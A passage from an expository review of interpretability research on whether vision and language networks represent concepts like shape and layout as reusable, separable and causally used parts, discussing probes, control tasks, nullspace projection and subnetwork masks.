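Making a model larger does not by itself fix the problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match pictures with text, including CLIP. One test, similar to the minimal pairs, uses images of city cars and country cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds, next to a city or country object such as a traffic light or a cow, in all eight combinations. A model's score is its accuracy on the combination it handles worst. Larger models were generally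 better at recognising ImageNet photographs (a rank correlation of 0.68), but size had almost no relation to the score on the cars (0.05). Two models with 83% accuracy on ImageNet scored 86% and 31% on the cars. The training data mattered more than size. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 79%, against 54% for an unfiltered collection of similar size.

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, came close to a minimal pair with ordinary photographs. They used an image generator to replace one object with an unrelated one, then asked whether the original object was in the picture. The right answer was always "no", but six openly available models answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time, apparently because of the rest of the scene. The swap weakened the models' preference for "yes", but often not enough to change the answer, so counting answers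 misses part of the effect. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (November 2026) found that current models still struggle with pictures that violate common expectations.

### Right answers from the wrong evidence

A network can also succeed on a test without applying the concept. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six standard tests of visual understanding without the pictures. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the pictures, and many described images they had not been given. A small text-only model, trained on questions from a chest X-ray set, beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on new questions from that set. Wording and general knowledge gave away many of the answers. Minimal pairs prevent models from succeeding this way, because the question stays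 the same while the right answer changes.

They do not close the loophole that Lovering and Pavlick left to `is_causal`, in which a model's answers follow the picture but its internal concepts do not. Some bird-recognition models show this problem. A concept bottleneck model first scores named concepts, such as "curved beak", and is then supposed to choose the species from those scores. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined such models on a standard collection of 200 species. One variant, which keeps extra numbers behind each score, got the species right 77% of the time and its concepts right 95% of the time. When they blurred the part of the bird that a concept described, the concept's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, although the species answer changed in 19% of cases.

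The training labels explain much of this. They assign the same concepts to every picture of a species, even when the wing a concept describes is out of sight, and they agree with people's descriptions of individual photographs only 82% of the time. A model that recognises the species can therefore match every concept label without detecting any of the concepts. Saralajew and colleagues built a second model that scores each concept from one small patch of the picture. Its scores for head concepts peaked on the head 80% of the time, but its scores for body concepts peaked on the body only 18% of the time, because it often used the head for those too. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

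In this second model, the species answer comes only from the concept scores, so the scores do affect the answer. But even if the model passed both `is_grounded` and `is_causal`, its internal states might depend on the wrong thing in the picture. For example, a "wing" score can depend on the head and still lead to the right species. Lovering and Pavlick's own pictures reduce this risk because every shape occurs with every layout and stroke, so no other feature can easily stand in for "oval".

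The same substitution can happen with probes. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained an ordinary probe to detect, for example, horses in a network's representation, and collected pictures without horses that it wrongly classified as containing them. They then trained a second probe with those pictures as its only examples of "horse". Across 148 concepts, the second kind of probe detected the actual concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary kind and 50% for guessing. A probe trained without any real examples of the concept could thus achieve most of what the ordinary probe did, presumably because things like fields and fences often appear with horses.

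### From the scene to the word

A stronger test of grounding would follow the connection through the network, from the thing to the word. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, did this with small language models trained from scratch. A language model receives words as code numbers and learns to predict the next one. The researchers trained the models mainly on conversations with young children, with notes on what was happening around them. They gave each word two unrelated code numbers, one for the notes and one for speech. Nothing in the input marked "book" in the notes and "book" in speech as related, so the model had to learn the connection.

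The test is again a minimal pair. The scene says that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this", with the next word left to predict. In the control, the scene mentions a toy instead. Wu and colleagues measured surprisal, which is high when the model gives a word a low probability:

surprisal = −log P(word | context)

The grounding gain is the surprisal of "book" after the wrong scene minus its surprisal after the right one. It was averaged over 100 nouns, ten contexts for each noun and 99 wrong objects. The gain grew steadily during training in transformers and in Mamba-2, a more recent design that reads its input in sequence. It stayed near zero in LSTMs, an older design that compresses everything it has read into one running summary.

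Early in training, how often a word's two forms appeared near each other predicted which words had the largest gains. Later, this frequency predicted less and less while the gains kept growing, so it cannot fully explain them. Subtler patterns in the text still could, since the models learn only from text.

Wu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the transformer responsible. They examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the input to another. Some heads in the middle layers, called aggregate heads, mainly carried information from the object in the scene to the position just before the spoken word. Late in training, switching these heads off raised the average surprisal of the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 4.76. Some effect was to be expected, because they had chosen the aggregate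 heads by a measure of influence on the prediction. But they had used the same measure to choose another group of heads, which gather information at the object's own position, and switching those off did not make the predictions worse.

The "world" in this first experiment was text, and Wu and colleagues accept that one could describe the result as binding symbols to other symbols. They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs, using an image network that had never learned from text, and edited the pictures to replace the object. The gain was smaller but grew in the same way, and switching off the aggregate heads again did more damage than switching off random ones. They also found many heads with the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5, a full-size model that answers questions about pictures, but left systematic interventions at that scale to future work.

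## Is it the same concept in every combination?

A network could name every picture correctly and still have no internal representation of what a row of ovals and a row of rectangles have in common. An argument that Lovering and Pavlick take from Fodor and Pylyshyn shows why that would matter. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This follows only if "rabbits" is the same concept in both premises, not just a similar one. Newborn rabbits, which can barely crawl, are slower than turtles, so if "newborn rabbits" could stand in for "rabbits", it would follow that turtles are slower than turtles.

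Two pictures almost never produce identical states, or lists of numbers, in a network. `is_token_of_type` allows the states for two vertical rows to differ in most of their numbers, as long as one fixed detector detects "vertical" in both.

### A detector for "vertical"

In the harder setting, Lovering and Pavlick trained the layout probe only on the three classes of smooth ovals and tested it on classes such as "blick", which consists of smooth rectangles.

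For every network, the probes were more than 99% accurate on classes they had seen. On unseen classes, probes trained on a single slice were around 75% accurate, well above chance, and probes trained on 15 classes did better. Lovering and Pavlick count the results as positive overall, but their pass mark is also 75%, so the single-slice result was borderline.

More varied training probably helps because many linear rules separate vertical ovals from horizontal ones, and some of them rely on details that only ovals have. Those rules misclassify some rectangles and polygons, so adding these shapes to the training data leads to a better rule. Changing the probe's training does not change the network's representations, so the better result shows that the network already had a largely reusable representation of "vertical". The requirement is only that some suitable procedure for finding it exists.

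Neuroscientists run the same kind of test on brains. They ordinarily train a decoder to read a variable from neural activity, using some trials of every experimental condition, and test it on other trials of the same conditions. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes a stricter version, which tests the decoder on conditions left out of its training. If the decoder still works, the brain represents the variable in an "abstract format".

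Such a format can develop with learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, monkeys learned a task with two sets of stimuli, each using a different pair of colours to signal the context. Early on, a cell's preference for one context in the first set did not predict its preference in the second (a correlation of −0.15, not significant). After learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one set worked on the other. Unlike in Lovering and Pavlick's comparison, where only the detector changed, the brain itself had changed.

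### Has the probe learned the distinction by itself?

A probe is itself a learner, so its success might reflect its own training more than anything in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Cat" might always have tag 7 and "dog" tag 31. Language contains no such pattern, so a probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. The comparison gives a score:

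selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe, a small network with one hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two did about equally well on the real tags, but the flexible probe could have memorised almost any labelling. Hewitt and Liang also tested the linear probe on a version of ELMo whose context-reading layers had random weights. The probe still reached 96.3%, compared with 96.6% on the second of ELMo's trained layers.

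The same doubt applies to the 99% score on seen classes. In the one-slice setting, any representation that separates the three classes is enough to achieve that score, even if nothing in it represents the concept "vertical".

Results on unseen classes answer this part of the objection. A control probe can only guess the tags of words missing from its training, because a random tag for "cat" gives no clue to the tag for "dog". Similarly, a probe that had only memorised that "dax" pictures are horizontal would have no basis for labelling a "blick". A probe that labels layouts correctly 75% of the time on unseen classes must be using something those classes share with the ones it was trained on.

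The network may not have learned that shared feature, however. A row of ovals and a row of rectangles fill similar parts of the picture, so a probe could detect the similarity from a representation that merely preserved the picture. Ruling that out requires a comparison with an untrained network. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) made one in a similar experiment, reported in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They trained linear probes on 10% of the possible combinations of concepts such as shape, size and position, and tested them on unseen combinations. Probes on a CLIP-type network with random weights were consistently among the least accurate. Training therefore seems to contribute something, at least for their pictures.

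Control tasks also have limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective of the probes compared, although other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. The difficulty is that success with random tags depends on the representation as well as the probe. A representation that identifies each word clearly makes it easier to memorise a tag for each word.

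### One direction for each concept?

A linear probe finds a direction in the space of a network's representations. If a network has a single concept "three", the step from two to three should go in the same direction whether the picture shows fingers or handwritten digits. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested this in 46 vision models. In symbols, the requirement is

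r(three) − r(two) = αv

Here r is the representation, v is a direction that must be the same for every pair of pictures, and α is a number that may vary between pairs. Two photographs rarely differ in number alone, so the researchers matched each picture of two things with a similar picture of three and subtracted one representation from the other. They then compared these differences by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular.

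The models had a detectable direction for the concept in 99.1% of tests within one kind of picture, but the direction carried over to other kinds in only 52.2% of tests. The carry-over rate was 99.3% for the change from dog to horse, 94.6% for young to old, 46.9% for two to three and 18.3% for dry to wet. Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern "fragmented linearity", meaning that a model learns the same concept several times, once for each kind of picture.

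Results also differed between models. In a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs, the step from two to three failed to carry over in 8 of 12 comparisons between dots, fingers, digits and spheres. In a CLIP model, it carried over in all 12, in the sense that the resemblance was reliably better than chance. The resemblance was still weak, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.29 across kinds of picture, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within a kind.

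Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that a direction carries over from one object to another when the visual cues stay the same. Wrinkles are a sign of age on both faces and hands, whereas a dirty kitchen and a dirty carpet share fewer cues. By that standard, Lovering and Pavlick's pictures are an easy test, since a vertical row looks much the same whatever shapes it contains. A network could pass `is_token_of_type` on these pictures and still have four separate versions of "three".

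Two probes can have a low cosine even when they represent the same concept. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) compared probes for an object's orientation across two categories of test data and found cosines of at most 0.20. The data only approximated the concept, so the probes would have differed somewhat even if the models had a single direction for orientation.

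The evidence from language models is mixed too. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a direction that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The direction became active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text about it, in several languages and even when the text did not name the bridge. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, which suggests that it did not stand for bridges or landmarks in general. This is a very clear case of one concept in many contexts, but the direction stands for a single object and was one of millions that the researchers extracted.

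A direction for a more abstract concept, the truth of an answer, behaved quite differently. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Gemma 3, an openly available model, to separate true from false answers to questions such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, the probe's scores reversed too. The probe might have been detecting which answer the situation called for, so they added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, much as Lovering and Pavlick added more classes.

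The more robust probe still failed in longer conversations. After a conversation about whether the model was conscious, or one in which it came to describe itself as a god, the probe scored false answers on that topic as more factual than true ones. Its scores for basic science questions stayed roughly stable. A picture of a "dax" has two other constituents that might interfere with "horizontal", whereas anything earlier in a conversation might interfere with how the probe scores a sentence, and no list of training examples can cover every possible conversation.

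Researchers may also have misnamed what such a probe detects, even if it detects the same thing throughout. According to *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), directions that seem to represent correctness may instead reflect how the model's probabilities are spread over the possible answers. A direction for a concept may also influence the output differently in different contexts. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that the direction that best promoted a concept in one context kept only 10–40% of its alignment with the concept in others.

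### Removing one constituent and keeping the rest

Reusable parts should also be separable, so that removing "vertical" leaves "oval" intact. For `is_modular`, Lovering and Pavlick removed concepts by iterative nullspace projection, a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to keep information such as gender from influencing a classifier's decisions. For a concept with two values, such as horizontal and vertical, it works as follows:

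1. Train a linear classifier to tell the two values apart. Its weights define a direction w, which one scales to length 1.
2. Subtract from every representation z its component along that direction:

   z' = z − (w·z)w

3. Train a new classifier on the altered representations. If it does better than guessing, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier can find the concept.

The classifier's score for z is w·z, the sum of the products of matching entries of w and z. After the subtraction, the score is w·z − (w·z)(w·w), which is zero because w·w = 1. Every representation now has the same score, so the classifier can't tell them apart.

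An invented example with two numbers per picture shows the effect. Let w = (0.8, 0.6) be the direction for layout:

| Picture | z | w·z | z' |
|---|---|---|---|
| horizontal ovals | (1, 7) | 5 | (−3, 4) |
| vertical ovals | (−7, 1) | −5 | (−3, 4) |
| horizontal rectangles | (7, −1) | 5 | (3, −4) |
| vertical rectangles | (−1, −7) | −5 | (3, −4) |

Horizontal and vertical ovals are now identical. Ovals and rectangles are as far apart as before, because the direction for shape, (−0.6, 0.8), is perpendicular to w. If the direction for shape were (1, 0), which is about 37 degrees from w, the subtraction would shrink the difference between ovals and rectangles to 60% of its size. In general, the subtraction multiplies the size of a difference by the sine of the angle between its direction and w.

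Uselis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, recognising concepts in new combinations requires this geometry. They assumed that linear probes trained on any suitable selection of combinations give the right answers on all the others, with the same confidence whichever selection they learned from. For concepts with two values and a standard training method, each representation must then be a sum of one vector per concept, with perpendicular directions for different concepts. If the representations of Lovering and Pavlick's pictures followed this pattern, eight vectors would account for all 18 classes.

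Real networks partly fit this pattern. In CLIP and two other families of vision models, the average cosine between the directions of different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Sums of one vector per concept accounted for 40–60% of the relevant variation. Models that fitted the pattern better were also more accurate on unseen combinations.

Step 3 is repeated because information about a concept is often spread across many directions. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to remove gender from a set of word representations, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, though a non-linear classifier could still recover gender 85% of the time. When a concept has three values, as layout does, the classifier has a row of weights for each, and one round removes everything along all three rows.

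Lovering and Pavlick reported results after the first round only, reasoning that it removes the most prominent direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) gives some support for stopping early. It found that a single projection based on group averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method did, and disturbed the remaining information less. But that projection came from a different calculation, so the finding does not guarantee that the first round of the iterative method is enough.

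In Lovering and Pavlick's experiment, one round was mostly enough for the probes they used, and the networks largely passed. Accuracy on the removed concept dropped to around chance, while accuracy on the other two stayed high. The results varied more when the tools were trained on one slice. With layout removed from CLIP's vision transformer, for example, accuracy on layout was slightly above chance in that setting, but far below chance when the training covered more classes. Lovering and Pavlick count anything at or below chance as a successful removal, which is a little generous, because a probe that scores far below chance may still be responding to the concept.

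Removing a concept in the one-slice setting also did more damage to the other concepts. Removing "vertical" from a "dax"-like picture sometimes made "oval" harder to detect. Lovering and Pavlick see this as a possible problem for modularity but call the evidence "hardly damning". The comparison between settings supports their view, because the representations were the same in both and better-trained tools could remove a concept with less damage. When every training example is a smooth oval, the classifier cannot learn which of the numbers it uses for layout also matter for shape.

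### Should concepts be separable at all?

`is_modular` assumes that a concept stays the same when its neighbours change, and Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that philosophers dispute this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) defines holism as the view that a change in the meaning of any one word changes the meanings of all the others. Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, contrasts holism with atomism and molecularism. Atomists hold that a word's meaning depends on no other words, which is close to Fodor's position. Molecularists hold that it depends on a few others; for example, "chase" might mean "try to catch".

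The case for holism starts from the idea that the inferences people draw with a word are part of what they mean by it. People link "squirrel" to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". If only some of these links belong to the meaning, there should be a principled way to say which, but many philosophers since Quine have doubted that there is one. If all of them belong, every word's meaning depends on every other's. Large language models have renewed interest in this view because they learn words from their distribution across a whole body of text. For a holist, a network in which "oval" shifts slightly when "vertical" disappears might have the concept in the same way people do.

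Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore replied that holistic meanings do not combine properly. People infer that a pet fish weighs less than three ounces, but this does not follow from what they infer about pets or about fish. Block answered that "weighs less than three ounces if it's a fish" can be one of the inferences that belong to "pet". He argued that ruling it out assumes that holism is false.

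The turtle example also raises another objection to holism. Someone who works out for the first time that turtles are slower than Ferraris gains a new belief about turtles. If every belief contributes to meaning, "turtles" means something slightly different in the conclusion than in the premise, so the inference fails. Many holists answer that the meanings are still similar enough. The example of the newborn rabbits shows that similarity can mislead, but it would seldom do so when the only difference is one extra belief.

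As Lovering and Pavlick ran it, `is_modular` is compatible with a mild holism. The formula requires the remaining concepts to survive, but the pass mark of 75% allows them some damage. Even a holist would have little reason to expect entanglement with their pictures, because every shape appears equally often with every layout, and knowing that a picture contains ovals doesn't help predict how they are arranged. Everyday concepts are often correlated. Most things with feathers are birds, and a network that could lose "feathers" without any effect on "bird" might have missed part of what people know about birds.

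## Does the network use the concept it carries?

A network can carry a concept without using it. A speedometer carries information about a car's speed, but breaking it does not slow the car down. Pavlick (2023) explains in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* that unless a network's symbol-like representations affect its behaviour, a critic can dismiss them as "purely epiphenomenal", meaning by-products with no effect. The `is_causal` test is meant to settle whether the representations affect behaviour.

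### Removing layout and asking for the name

Lovering and Pavlick use the same projection as for `is_modular` to remove layout from the representation of a picture, say a "dax". They then pass the result to the classifier that chooses among the 18 names. If the classifier relies on layout, it should no longer distinguish "dax" from "slup", which differs only in layout, but it should still distinguish "dax" from "blick", which differs in shape.

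If the system calls a "dax" a "slup", the answer counts as wrong about layout and right about shape and stroke. To pass, a system must score no better than chance on the removed concept and stay above the usual 75% on the others.

All five networks failed the test. With layout removed, they still chose names with the right layout far more often than chance, and the same happened with shape and stroke. The results held whether Lovering and Pavlick trained the tools on one slice or on nearly all of them, and whether they tested on seen or unseen classes. When they tried more rounds of removal, accuracy fell for every concept, including the ones they were trying to keep, so the networks failed in a different way.

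### Two copies of the same concept

These networks had largely passed `is_modular`, in which the same removal left the probes unable to detect the removed concept. A small invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a representation has three numbers. The first two both store shape (1 for ovals, −1 for rectangles), and the third stores layout (1 for horizontal, −1 for vertical). The shape probe happens to read only the first number, while the name classifier reads the second and third. Removing shape along the probe's direction sets the first number to zero:

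| Picture | Before removal | After removal | What the shape probe reads | What the name classifier reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horizontal ovals | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| horizontal rectangles | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) | 0 | (−1, 1) |
| vertical ovals | (1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) | 0 | (1, −1) |
| vertical rectangles | (−1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) | 0 | (−1, −1) |

The shape probe now gets the same input for every picture, so it does no better than chance. A layout probe that reads the third number still works, so the system passes `is_modular`. But the name classifier's input is unchanged and it still gets every name right, so the system fails `is_causal`.

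The example works only because the probe and the classifier rely on different numbers. If the probe had given equal weight to both copies, the projection would have deleted both. In a real network, the two can easily rely on different numbers because they learn different tasks, often from different sets of classes.

It also depends on using the old probe after the removal. A new probe, trained on the altered representations, would find the second copy. Lovering and Pavlick do not mention retraining their probes at this point, and a diagram in Pavlick's (2022) slides, *No One Metric is Enough!*, shows the layout classifier being trained first and then applied to the output of the "layout remover". So their `is_modular` result probably shows only that one particular probe could no longer find the concept, not that the concept was gone. This makes the failure on `is_causal` less surprising.

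In the experiment, extra rounds of removal damaged everything together. If separate duplicates were the whole explanation, those rounds should have fixed the problem. In the example, a second round would delete the second number and leave layout untouched, and the system would pass. Either the remaining information about each concept was mixed with information about the others, or the tool was too crude to separate them.

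### Composite concepts as symbols of their own

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the network may represent "oval" and "horizontal", and also represent "oval and horizontal" as a separate symbol. The name classifier might then use only the composite symbol.

This possibility is more awkward for the test than duplicate copies are, because even a perfect linear removal would not help. Suppose a representation has one number for each of four names, and the number for the correct name is 1 while the rest are 0. The first two names are for horizontal things and the last two for vertical things. A linear probe can read layout by adding the first two numbers and subtracting the last two. Removing that direction changes the representation of a "dax" as follows:

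(1, 0, 0, 0) → (0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25)

The layout probe's score is now 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and it is also zero for the other three names. The average representation is the same for horizontal and vertical things, so even a new linear probe, trained in the usual way, would do no better than chance. But the largest number is still the one for "dax". A classifier that picks the largest number gets all four names right, and therefore the layout too.

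Composite symbols alone could not explain the results of the earlier tests. If the network had only these symbols, a probe trained only on "dax", "slup" and "surp" would have no basis for recognising the layout of a "blick", but the real probes recognised it about three-quarters of the time. Lovering and Pavlick therefore propose that the network has symbols for both the composite concepts and their parts. They think that whether this would satisfy Fodor depends on how the two are related. If the network cannot represent "oval and horizontal" without also representing "oval", the composite concept might still count as built from its parts.

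They also consider that the removal may have failed. Their method deletes only linear information, and they applied it only to the final representation. Because the test applies to the whole system, including its tools, they cannot tell which component caused a failure. They found no evidence of a direct causal connection between constituents and composites, but leave open whether one exists. In slides for a June 2022 talk, Pavlick described the causal results as "very much in progress".

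### Following the concepts through the layers

Another of their hypotheses is that the network does build names from constituents, but gradually. Early layers would represent "oval" and "horizontal", later layers would combine them, and by the final layer only the composite concept would affect the name. Removing "horizontal" from the final layer would then be too late to change the name.

To look into this, Lovering and Pavlick trained four classifiers at each layer, one each for layout, shape and stroke, and one that named the class directly. If the names depend on the constituents, mistakes about the constituents should account for mistakes about the names. Suppose the three probes at some layer are right 90%, 80% and 95% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. The chance that all three are right about a picture is

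0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684

so the direct classifier at that layer should be right about 68% of the time. If the probes tend to fail on the same pictures, the figure could be as high as 80%, and if they never do, it would be 65%. Lovering and Pavlick combined the probes' actual predictions, so they did not need to assume independence.

The overall accuracies fitted the hypothesis fairly well. Constituents became readable in earlier layers than composites, and for most networks the direct classifier was about as accurate as the combined probes, and often slightly better, especially in the networks trained from scratch. But the order in which constituents and composites became readable is weak evidence, because it was almost inevitable. Anyone who can name a "dax" can look up its layout, shape and stroke, so the constituents should be at least as easy to read as the name. Guessing a constituent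 from two or three options also succeeds far more often than guessing a composite from 18.

A stricter test is to compare the probes with the direct classifier on individual pictures. If the shape probe mistakes the ovals in a particular "dax" for rectangles, and the other two probes are right, the direct classifier should call that picture a "blick". Lovering and Pavlick measured this agreement with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the two sets of answers are independent and 1 when each determines the other. Agreement was low until the final layer for most networks, with CLIP's vision transformer as a possible exception. The probes and the direct classifier made mistakes at similar rates, but on different pictures.

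Lovering and Pavlick call this inconclusive. If an early layer does not distinguish ovals from rectangles, the probe and the classifier both have to guess. Two independent guesses between two shapes agree only half the time, even when both depend on the same inadequate representation. The high agreement at the final layer is also hard to interpret, because two classifiers that are nearly always right will nearly always agree. The analysis does not change a layer and measure the effect on later ones, so it cannot establish whether later layers use what earlier ones represent.

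### Looking for the parts in the weights

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, took a different approach to the same problem. They looked for constituents in the network's weights, which meant they did not have to choose a layer in advance or rely on a probe. They asked whether a network that has learned a rule with two conditions contains a separate part for each condition. One of their rules was that a picture must show one shape inside another and touching it. The experiment went as follows:

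1. Train a network on sets of four pictures, three of which follow the rule, and have it pick the odd one out. Guessing gives 25%.
2. Freeze the weights and learn a mask, which switches each weight on or off. The weights left on form a subnetwork, and the mask's task is to find one that detects "inside" and ignores contact.
3. Test the subnetwork on sets in which the odd picture breaks only the "inside" condition, and on sets in which it breaks only the contact condition.
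4. Delete the subnetwork from the full network and run both tests again.

If the network has a separate part for "inside", the subnetwork should do better on the "inside" sets than on the contact sets, and the reverse should hold for the network without it. If the network has only learned what a picture with both properties looks like, each should score about the same on both kinds of set.

Learning the mask means minimising

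error(w ⊙ m) + λ × (number of weights left on)

Here w is the list of weights, m is a list of ones and zeros, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and λ sets a small penalty for every weight that stays on. There are too many combinations of ones and zeros to try them all, so Lepori and colleagues let each entry of m take any value between 0 and 1. As training went on, they pushed the entries towards 0 or 1 until each was practically one or the other.

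For pictures, they combined "inside", "contact" and "number" (of shapes) into three rules, and used two residual networks, ResNet-50 and a wider version of it. For sentences, they used BERT-Small, a language model with four layers, and two kinds of grammatical agreement. In one, the subject and verb had to be both singular or both plural, so the odd one out might be "the senator to the side of the parents are young". The other was agreement between words such as "himself" and the nouns they refer to. They trained three networks for each rule and learned three masks for each part.

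Isolating the parts worked every time. In all 16 combinations of network, rule and part, the subnetwork did significantly better on the condition it had been trained to detect. Deletion had a clearly selective effect in only half of them. For the pictures, the results of the deletion test were:

| Rule | Part deleted | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside and contact | inside | not significant | not significant |
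| inside and contact | contact | not significant | significant |
| inside and number | inside | significant | not significant |
| inside and number | number | significant | not significant |
| contact and number | contact | significant | significant |
| contact and number | number | not significant | not significant |

In BERT-Small, the effect was significant for the subject, the pronoun and the noun it refers to, but not for the verb.

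A control experiment shows why the deletion test matters more. Lepori and colleagues trained masks on networks with random weights, which had never learned any rule, and still found subnetworks that detected one condition and not the other. When there are enough random weights to choose from, training a mask can create a detector that the network never had. Deleting these subnetworks reduced the rest of the network to chance performance on everything, and in BERT-Small it often damaged performance on the wrong condition, so the predicted pattern did not appear. In ResNet-50, results for the three parts without a significant deletion effect also did not differ significantly from those for random networks. Two of these parts belong to the rule about "inside" and contact.

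The comparison with random networks slightly favours the trained ones. For each mask in the trained networks, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 settings and kept the one that produced the most selective damage on a separate set of examples. They reused these settings for the random networks rather than searching again.

They suggest that the network trained on contact and number handles contact in a small, separate part and spreads number more widely. But in two of the three ResNet-50 models, the contact subnetwork was not quite small, taking up 31–42% of the weights in the layers they searched, while the number subnetwork took up only about 1–2%. If the rest of the network could also detect number, one would expect to find a tiny subnetwork that can detect number by itself but whose deletion does not specifically harm number detection. This would be the problem of the two copies again, this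 time in the weights.

### Transformers and pretraining

These results don't cover vision transformers. Lepori and colleagues looked for parts only in networks that had learned their rule with more than 90% accuracy, and their vision transformer never did. Its best scores over 16 training settings were 46% for inside and contact, 86% for contact and number, and 54% for inside and number. This gap is unfortunate because CLIP's vision transformer was the possible exception in the layer analysis, and Pavlick had suggested in her slides that a pretrained transformer might do better on causal tests.

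Pretrained BERT-Small networks showed selective damage more reliably in all the language tasks, although two of the three pretrained networks failed to learn the rule for singular pronouns. Pretraining made no clear difference to ResNet-50. But that network was pretrained only on unlabelled pictures from the same experiment, so we can infer little from this result about networks pretrained on large collections of photographs.

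### Why the two studies differ

Lepori and colleagues' results are more encouraging than those of `is_causal`, but their test is easier to pass. It requires that deleting a part does more damage to one condition than to the other, whereas `is_causal` requires accuracy on the removed concept to fall to chance while accuracy on the rest stays high. If deleting a part costs a network some of its ability to detect "inside" and a little of its ability to detect contact, the network could pass Lepori and colleagues' test but fail `is_causal`.

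A probe finds directions from which the concept can be read, whether or not the network uses them. A mask has to leave a working path from the picture to the answer, so it is more likely to find weights that the network uses, though it can miss other paths that perform the same function. Neither isolating a part of the network nor deleting it shows that the part is reusable. Lepori and colleagues describe earlier work in which Csordás and colleagues found separate subnetworks for addition and multiplication in a single network, but a subnetwork that solved one portion of a dataset often failed on another.

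Researchers have since questioned whether masks find real parts. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a way of dividing up a network can preserve all its predictions without revealing any modular structure, and also requires that the masks for different parts overlap very little. Lepori and colleagues had checked this in one of their models and found low overlap between masks for different conditions and fairly high overlap between repeated masks for the same condition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises the more basic objection that if the weights outside a subnetwork really don't matter, switching them halfway off should have the same effect as switching them off completely. The paper considers subnetworks found with learned masks very unlikely to survive such partial deletions, because the masks were trained only with weights that end up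 fully on or fully off.

The clearest recent success comes from removing several directions at once from a network's running state. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, used a standard from neuroscience called double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second area does the opposite. They studied recurrent networks, which process input step by step, that had been trained on 11 tasks from laboratory experiments, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. For each task, they learned a set of directions that carried enough information to perform it, then deleted those directions at every step.

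In networks where most units contributed similarly to both tasks, deleting the units assigned to each task gave a dissociation score of 0.00, because it damaged the other task too much. Deleting sets of perpendicular directions gave 0.37, and allowing other angles between the directions gave 0.47. So the two abilities were partly separable, though not by deleting units. Unlike Lovering and Pavlick, Saha and colleagues chose directions for their usefulness in the task and removed them throughout the computation, not only at the end. But their two tasks never have to combine into a single answer, as "oval" and "horizontal" do in "dax". They also applied their method to vision and language models, separating content from style and grammar from meaning. There they checked which pictures or sentences ended up close together in each set of directions, which shows that the information is separable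 but not that the models use it.

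## When does an intervention tell us about the network and not about the tool?

Lovering and Pavlick could not say why their networks failed `is_causal`. The networks may not use "oval" and "horizontal" to choose a name, or the removal method may have left enough of each concept for the name classifier to keep using it. A powerful enough tool can also cause the opposite error, making a network seem to use a concept that it does not ordinarily use. Other studies have found errors of both kinds.

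### How to score an intervention

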